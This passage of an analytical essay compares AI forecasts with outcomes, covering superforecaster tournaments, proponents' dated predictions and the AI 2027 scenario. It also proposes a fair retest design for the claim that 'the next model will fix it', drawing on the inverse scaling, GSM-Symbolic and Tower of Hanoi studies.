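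Both benchmarks also appeared in a much larger exercise. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) posts give the split as 80 experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics and 89 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025 it had the results for 38 of the questions. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what AI actually achieved, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

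| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 a 50% guess would have scored. The superforecasters also forecast MATH scores poorly. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, partly because Google reported Minerva's score of 50.3% only around the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, but not by enough.

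The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in all these cases, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

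The institute also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, a kind of baseline that Marcus's lists lacked. One rule assumes that nothing will change and the other extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

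Accuracy on the resolved questions was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. Being right about the MATH benchmark is therefore little reason to trust a forecaster more about distant events. One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, so his judgment takes the place of a definition. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

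### Panels since ChatGPT

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

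The hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than they forecast. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them. A model that could solve 20% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the jump to 33% is weaker evidence of a sudden gain in ability than it seems.

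In another survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November 2026 Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. If mathematicians accept the proof, it came about fourteen years before the deadline. The forecast would still score a respectable 0.16, because the score doesn't depend on how early the event happens. The panel's forecasts for nearer dates would show the error in timing.

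Murphy and colleagues noted that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. People outside the companies who expected rapid progress have been easier to compare with events, because 421 of them answered a survey about 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end in something like human extinction. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

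| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
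| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On benchmarks, these forecasters were much more accurate than the 2022 panel. They predicted two results almost exactly, but guessed too low on two and too high on one. Timing explains some of their accuracy, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and people who answered afterward had an easier job. The model's scores raised the starting point on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

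The same people also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical and biological weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three happened, giving an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. They had doubted that a model could give a novice real help in making a weapon. OpenAI alone judged these questions, and some respondents thought it had a reason to keep its ratings low.

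### Four dated claims by proponents

Geoffrey Hinton made the oldest and best known of these claims at a Toronto conference in autumn 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown 55% since 2016.

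Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence separates a claim about ability from a claim about jobs, which he had originally combined. The claim about jobs was wrong, and the claim about ability is only partly true. Programs match specialists at spotting some conditions, but *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) found that GPT-5 correctly diagnosed only 30% of a set of difficult cases, against 83% for qualified radiologists. Later models have probably narrowed the gap, but Hinton's five-year deadline passed in 2021.

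Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the chatbot company Inflection, wrote on Twitter in June 2023 that "LLM hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025." He set no threshold, and "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year, but the prediction was wrong on either reading. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that, in its own tests, o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures, twice the rate of its predecessor o1. Ordinary users would have seen fewer false answers, because the test uses questions chosen to provoke mistakes and the model could not search the web, but that rate is still too high to count as "largely eliminated."

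In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that "in three to six months" AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that within twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, the forecast was plainly wrong in September 2025, when the six months ended. Even at Google, which builds its own coding models, the chief executive said in October that AI generated nearly half of the code. Amodei said the same month that his forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers.

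Anthropic's later figures make even the narrow version doubtful. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and tools in May 2026. This is compatible with Amodei's statement if he was counting code that programmers later threw away, or only certain teams. But 80% is well short of "essentially all", and May 2026 was two months after the deadline. He was perhaps a year too early about his own company, and still further off about the industry. However, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of little change would have been much more wrong about Anthropic than his was.

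OpenAI is the only one of the four that can claim to have met its deadline. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." On September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal, which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities.

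Altman deserves some credit for naming a month and admitting that he might fail. But his announcement included no test that an outsider could run, and OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That is consistent with a system that works under direction, and human interns need help too, but a skeptic could use the same data to argue that OpenAI missed the goal. A judge chosen in October 2025 might have agreed with either side.

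If "will" means a probability of 90%, Hinton, Suleyman and Amodei each score 0.81, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on the olympiad. The panel and the proponents made errors of about the same size in opposite directions. People remember these claims partly because they failed, so the claims are not a fair sample of what proponents have said.

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave this about a 6% chance. He thought Anthropic deserved credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate milestones.

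### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes the kind of milestones that Greenblatt found lacking in Anthropic's forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until it automates all its programming and then builds superintelligence in 2027. It gives figures for many measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. Lifland was one of the forecasters who badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2021, a prediction he later called "quite poor".

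AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast, and put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at roughly $20 billion against $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company.

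Unlike Marcus, who also graded himself, the AI 2027 forecasters described their misses and published a spreadsheet with every figure, so critics can redo the calculations. The results depend on several choices. A plain average of all fifteen individual predictions puts progress at 75% of the predicted pace, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The forecasters preferred to average by category, which gave them a lower mark. They were less strict about the length of coding task that AI can handle. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, but at 104% of the pace in a later version that corrected an error. They reported both figures, but readers in 2025 saw only the original graph, so the prediction should be scored against that one.

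The biggest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, which the authors put at only 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had questioned the grading, one of them said this was mostly because they now thought AI had been helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario.

Many of *AI 2027*'s qualitative predictions came true, but some were easy. Its authors admitted that its passage on training models to follow a written specification was already accurate when they published it. The scenario correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while specialized coding agents changed programmers' work. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors later estimated the real gap at zero to two months. One reader objected that they had not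 said which company was ahead, and that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found the scenario only about one month behind at the end of September 2025, but its writer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, or "about 75%". Part of the rise may come from a change in method, since the project dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which it had done badly. It also recorded two clear misses. The scenario had China's government consolidating the country's AI companies in mid-2026, and the project thought it would have heard if that had happened. The largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the project suspected that it had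 chosen a poor survey question to measure this.

Grading the scenario by its pace is lenient. Under the rules for a resolvable prediction, 85% by mid-2025 was wrong, just as Brooks's predictions are wrong when a date passes. A pace of 65% treats the miss as a delay, so no deadline can refute the scenario as a whole. But a pace is more informative than a list of misses for learning how fast AI is moving, and 65% of the pace in a scenario this extreme is far from what most skeptics expected. The scenario's dates were also earlier than some of its authors' own. In 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman programmer was as likely to arrive after 2030 as before, which put his midpoint about three years later than the scenario's date.

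Their forecasts have since moved later, during 2025, and then earlier, in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after faster progress than he expected. In August they clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts harder to refute, because a missed date will not count against them if companies or governments slow development down.

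In November 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if so, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. It was the item on which they had graded themselves worst in February. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought some people were overreacting.

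### Test scores and practical effects

The 2022 tournament and Hinton's prediction about radiologists fit the common belief that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical effects, but the forecasts for 2025 mostly don't. Dwarkesh Patel expressed this belief by saying that models get more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict.

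Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue, predicting $17 billion when the answer was about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the survey's starting figure for revenue was too low. Epoch AI checked that explanation for the whole group. The corrected figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even someone who expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

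Cotra then predicted $110 billion for December 2026, which may also be too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue was already over $40 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion over a year. Together, the two companies were nearly at her figure with months still to go, even without xAI.

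By contrast, the survey overestimated public concern. Its median forecast for the share of Americans who see technology as the country's main problem was about three times too high, and AI 2027 made a similar mistake. Revenue and public concern are both practical effects, so forecasts of practical effects have no single typical error. The errors probably differ because a company can start paying for a coding assistant in an afternoon, while replacing radiologists takes the agreement of hospitals, regulators, insurers and patients, and voters have many other things to worry about. Forecasters can also extend a recent trend in revenue, which is harder to do for attitudes.

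When the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI in about two and a half years, Altman thought it could happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a stricter question, so Altman and the panel could both be right. It asked when three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion, and the median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

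The evidence conflicts on whether good test scores carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. He looked at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Inside OpenAI, that length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implied, and he found the gap widening. METR based its much faster estimate on Anthropic, but Naam used little data from that company because it had not released comparable detail.

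Greenblatt's results suggest that benchmarks can understate or overstate what AI can do. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's figures when the results are easy to check. He had expected a factor of about four and called this a key place where he had been wrong. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the tasks AI can handle are two or three times shorter than METR's figures, and he thought that gap was not growing quickly. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, so a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend is likely to be too cautious about work that a program can check and too optimistic about work that only a person can judge.

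## How to score the reply that the next model will fix it

When a skeptic publishes a mistake by a language model, proponents often reply that the next model will fix it. They have often been right about the particular mistake, but it is harder to tell whether they have been right about the kind. A proponent who names neither a model nor a date can also repeat the reply forever. Both sides can address these problems by agreeing on a retest before the new model comes out.

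### Alexander's argument and Marcus's answer

Scott Alexander made the best-known version of the argument in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, where he explained why he had bet Vitor that image generators would improve. In the cycle he described, a company releases a model that does amazing things, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and concludes that they need true intelligence. Months or a few years later a bigger model does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander wrote that language models might still lack something that people have, but that Marcus's examples were no evidence of it, because each one "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model".

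Alexander tested this by giving the newest version of GPT-3, word for word, nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Asked to continue a sentence about putting one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 had counted 24 cookies, and the newer model counted four. GPT-2 had written that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, and the newer model wrote Greek. Alexander scored the newer model between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of six. Each time, he also tried a similar prompt in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

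In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but held that the general problems remained. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis had sorted GPT-3's mistakes into biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. In his view, no later model had solved any of these. He also gave a new example. In 2022 many people were excited to find that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. GPT-3 listed burying the cow and the birth of a new cow as steps, and gave nine months as the answer.

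Alexander's own count doesn't quite support his claim about "each example", since between two and four of the nine GPT-2 prompts still failed. He blamed some of the failures on Marcus's wording, with good reason, since the newer GPT-3 went wrong when it continued a story about keys left in a pub but answered correctly when he asked directly where the keys were. But he didn't ask GPT-2 the reworded question, so the improvement might have come from the wording, the model or both. The result is also weak evidence about size, which was the point of his title, because Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers.

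More seriously, Davis found that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have seen whether the newer model did worse on others. When Davis ran the newer version on all the questions from the 2020 article, the improvement was "far more modest than one might have expected", according to Marcus, and some answers had got worse.

### Why both can be right

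Alexander was mostly writing about failure items, single published prompts that a model got wrong. Marcus was writing about failure classes, the general kinds of error those prompts are supposed to illustrate. A new model can get most of the items in a class right and still make that kind of error.

Suppose an old model gets 20% of everyday-reasoning questions wrong and its successor gets 5% wrong. Most of the published mistakes will disappear, as Alexander expects. But Marcus and Davis tried about 150 prompts on GPT-3 in 2020, and if they tried the same number on the successor, they would still find seven or eight mistakes. Even if a later model got only 0.5% wrong, they would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰). Both sides could therefore say that events had proved them right while the error rate fell to a fortieth of its original level.

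The claim that the next model will fix it can't be proved wrong as stated, because a proponent can always wait for another model. Marcus's claim that the models were still "very easy" to break has a similar problem, since he did not say how many attempts it would have to take before he considered them hard to break. He also wrote that he could retire if language models on their own stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he did not say how anyone could tell that this had happened.

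Alexander soon made some claims that could be proved wrong. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives probabilities for five of his beliefs, two of them about what will happen before 2030. He gave 97% to someone releasing a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022, and 66% to a model making few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, so that it might beat a ten-year-old child. The 66% forecast is about the class. Its Brier score will be 0.12 if it comes true and 0.44 if it does not. The chatbots of 2026 would probably beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's, but people could still argue about what counts as "few" errors.

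This forecast is more cautious than his remark about "a year or two". Alexander allowed more than seven years for the class of flubs to disappear and still gave it a one-in-three chance of remaining. He was confident that particular flubs would be fixed but much less confident about the general problem, so he and Marcus disagreed less than their titles suggested.

He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the comparison is useful. We don't usually conclude from a child's silly answers that she has no understanding of the world, and a model's score means little unless we know how people do on the same questions.

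### A retest that either side could lose

To turn the reply into a prediction that can be scored, the two sides can collect every failure that skeptics published about one model in a fixed period, perhaps 400 prompts, and draw 100 at random. The draw should be random because proponents would choose the failures that are easiest to fix, and skeptics would choose the hardest. The two sides then freeze the exact wording, the correct answers and the grading rules. They should also freeze some prompts that the old model got right because, as Davis pointed out, a retest of failures alone can show improvement but not decline.

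Next they name the new model and a deadline. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and a proponent could have called any of them "the next model". If five models each have an independent 20% chance of reaching the pass mark by luck, there is a 67% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8⁵), so someone who picks the model afterward can usually find one that passed. "The default model in ChatGPT on June 30, 2027" would be a better wording than "the next model" because it still applies if OpenAI changes its product names.

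The terms also have to settle whether reasoning-trained models count. When Marcus proposed a bet on GPT-4, he assumed it would have essentially the same design as GPT-3 but more data. Benjamin Todd argued in the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that reasoning models are much better at the tasks in question because they can double-check their work, but are still fundamentally language models with extra reinforcement learning. If the terms don't cover such models, a skeptic can dismiss a success by calling the model a different kind of program, even if a proponent counts it as the next model.

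The evaluator runs the old model again alongside the new one, with the same settings and several tries at each prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Because skeptics publish the wrong answers, some of their examples will pass on a rerun even though the model has not changed. Without rerunning the old model, the evaluator would mistake those passes for improvements in the new one. Companies also change and withdraw their models, so the evaluator should use a fixed version, ideally one whose files anyone can download and keep.

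The evaluator then repeats the comparison on fresh variants, which are new problems of the same kind that cannot have been in the training data. Marcus suspected that OpenAI's secret training data might include his published examples. A model can also learn the right answers unintentionally, from articles about the mistakes. For the dead cow, one variant might say that a vase shattered on Monday and ask which day it will be whole again. Another might say that a pond froze on Monday and ask when it could be liquid again, so that a model cannot pass by always answering "never". The people who write the variants shouldn't try them on either model first, because keeping only those that the old model failed would bring back the chance failures that the control was meant to remove.

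Tools need their own rule, because a system can improve even if the model inside it does not. If the new model has a calculator and the old one does not, the difference in their scores mostly measures the effect of the calculator. The evaluator can test both models without tools, and then again with the same tools.

Finally, both sides set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, if the new model fixes 44% of the old model's failures on fresh variants, a proponent can call that rapid progress while a skeptic points to the other 56%. One reasonable mark is that the new model must fix at least half.

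### A worked example

The share of failures that the new model fixes is (n − o) / (1 − o), where o is the old model's pass rate on the rerun and n is the new model's pass rate on the same problems.

| Problems | Old model, rerun | New model | Share of remaining failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 30% | 85% | (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 79% |
| Fresh variants | 28% | 60% | (0.60 − 0.28) / 0.72 = 44% |

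The old model passes 30% of the published failures on a second try, so only the other 70% were left to fix, and the new model fixed 79% of those. Without rerunning the old model as a control, a proponent would say that the new model had fixed 85% of the published failures.

On fresh variants, the new model fixed only 44% of the old model's failures. The old model did about equally well on both sets (30% and 28%), which suggests that the variants are no harder than the originals. So the new model's extra success on the published prompts probably came from their being in its training data, or from developers training it on those particular mistakes. Alexander would be right that most of the published failures had been fixed, but Marcus would be right that the kind of error remained, since the new model still gets 40% of the new problems wrong.

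With a pass mark of half, the reply fails, and a proponent who had given it an 80% chance of success scores 0.64. But if the evaluator used only 100 variants, the margin of error around the 44% runs from about 29% to 59%, so the true figure could easily be above half. The evaluator would need about 1,000 variants to show that a result of 44% is clearly below the mark. If the two sides can't test that many, they should agree beforehand that the measured figure decides the matter, however close it is to half.

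### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Proponents who expect the next model to fix a problem usually assume that a larger model will be better at it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. Each entry needed at least 300 examples, and paid workers who checked the answers to the winning tasks agreed with at least 98% of those they saw. The organizers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which prevented contestants from winning with a task that exploited one company's quirks. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the criteria for the larger prizes.

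One winning task, Memo Trap, asked models to end a quotation with the word "heavy" and gave them the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder", probably because they had learned the proverb better. Modus Tollens stated that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. It then asked whether it follows that he doesn't have a pet. Smaller models answered yes, which is correct, and larger ones answered no. This was partly because the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that tends to say yes could get 100% without any logic.

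Some of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, performance still fell on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one. The paper's first version had changed the prompts, which made the comparison unfair, but later versions used the contest's exact wording. Adding one solved example to each prompt ended the steady decline on the four tasks that had shown it.

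Scores that rise with scale can still be low, so a proponent in 2022 should not have taken this as proof that scale would fix the failures. Wei and colleagues warned that the largest model often did no better than the smallest, and that on questions containing "not" even the best model was close to guessing. GPT-4's results the next year, which McKenzie and colleagues reported for five tasks, were mixed. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, but on Memo Trap it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. A prediction that GPT-4 would fix both would have been right about Modus Tollens and wrong about Memo Trap.

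Those results are out of date because they came before reasoning-trained models, but smaller models still do better on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems, out of 1,485 in five benchmarks, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) beat those with 70 billion or more. The small models got 66.1% of these right and the large ones 41.5%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because selecting the problems where small models did best also selects for their lucky answers. Testing on new problems of the same kind would give a better estimate.

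### GSM-Symbolic

Researchers at Apple, led by Iman Mirzadeh, tested whether language models can reason about arithmetic. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They called the resulting 5,000 questions GSM-Symbolic. They tested 25 models, found that scores dropped on the variants, and concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

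Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and analysed the results more carefully. Only eight showed a statistically significant drop. If no model had got worse, about one of the 20 would have shown such a drop by chance, so the drop was real for some of the eight. The result is less clear for the other 12, because the test can miss a small drop. On 100 original questions, a model that is right 80% of the time will typically score about four points above or below 80 by luck.

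They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions, although the Apple researchers had written that the range did not increase significantly. Large numbers make the arithmetic harder even for a model that understands the problem. When the analysis allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The worked example above guards against this mistake by testing an old model on both sets, since equal scores suggest that the sets are equally hard.

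Długosz and colleagues then reworded the solved examples they gave each model before the question. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four new formats. They attributed the behaviour of only two models to patterns learned from training data. One of the others, phi-2, had trouble with large numbers, and its drop vanished when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. These findings weaken the general claim that language models were not reasoning, but they also show that the models were fragile, since a change of format could raise or lower their scores.

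The retest doesn't show whether later models fixed the problem. It covered only models from the original study, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and left out OpenAI's models and the harder variants that contained irrelevant clauses. To test the proponents' reply, someone would have to write new variants and run both old and new models on them, because the original variants have been public long enough for newer models to have trained on them.

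### Apple's puzzles and the replies to them

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning-trained models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks need at least seven moves, and eight need at least 255 (2⁸ − 1). The researchers ran 25 samples for each puzzle size and model, and a program checked every move. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles but scored almost zero beyond a certain size, and giving them the solution method did not help.

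Critics argued that a model might know the solution but be unable to write out thousands of moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that, in preliminary testing, several models wrote a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, with very high accuracy. This was good evidence that the models knew the method. But it doesn't show that a newer model fixed the failure, because only the test had changed. The new test also measured a different skill, since writing a well-known program doesn't require carrying out its steps without a mistake.

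In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out. They replied to the complaint about length that on eight disks the models usually made their first mistake around move 40, long before they could have run out of space. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words, so unlucky sampling over a long answer was not the main cause either.

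The researchers accepted some of the criticism of a puzzle called River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. The revised version dropped those cases, as well as Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The researchers kept their main conclusion because most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

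Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran a more independent check with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

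Some of the skeptics' evidence therefore held up. The worst River Crossing results came from puzzles that were impossible to solve, but answer length didn't explain all the Tower of Hanoi failures. The retest didn't show whether Gemini was better than the models in Apple's study, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues estimated the older models' scores from Apple's graphs and didn't rerun those models under the new conditions. They also ran only ten trials per setting, and a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

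Because a program can check each move, puzzles also show exactly where a model goes wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed so that models cannot rely on remembered answers, gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to move seven disks. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. It kept making illegal moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle needs at least 127. All of these puzzle results come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they are a weak guide to the abilities of the leading models of late 2026.

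### Which kinds of failure have closed

Letter counting is one of the clearest cases of a failure that has nearly disappeared. In 2024 chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models. Each model answered five questions 100 times with reasoning switched off and 100 times with it set high. With reasoning, their combined accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, and wrong answers fell by about 97%, from 590 to 20 out of 3,000. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting.

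The 3,000 answers came from only five questions, so they are weaker evidence about letter counting in general than answers to 3,000 different questions would be. The improvement also came from changing a setting in the same models. A proponent can fairly reply that developers added this kind of reasoning after skeptics had published the failures, but some models still miscount when they have to answer immediately, as a skeptic can point out.

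| Kind of failure | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
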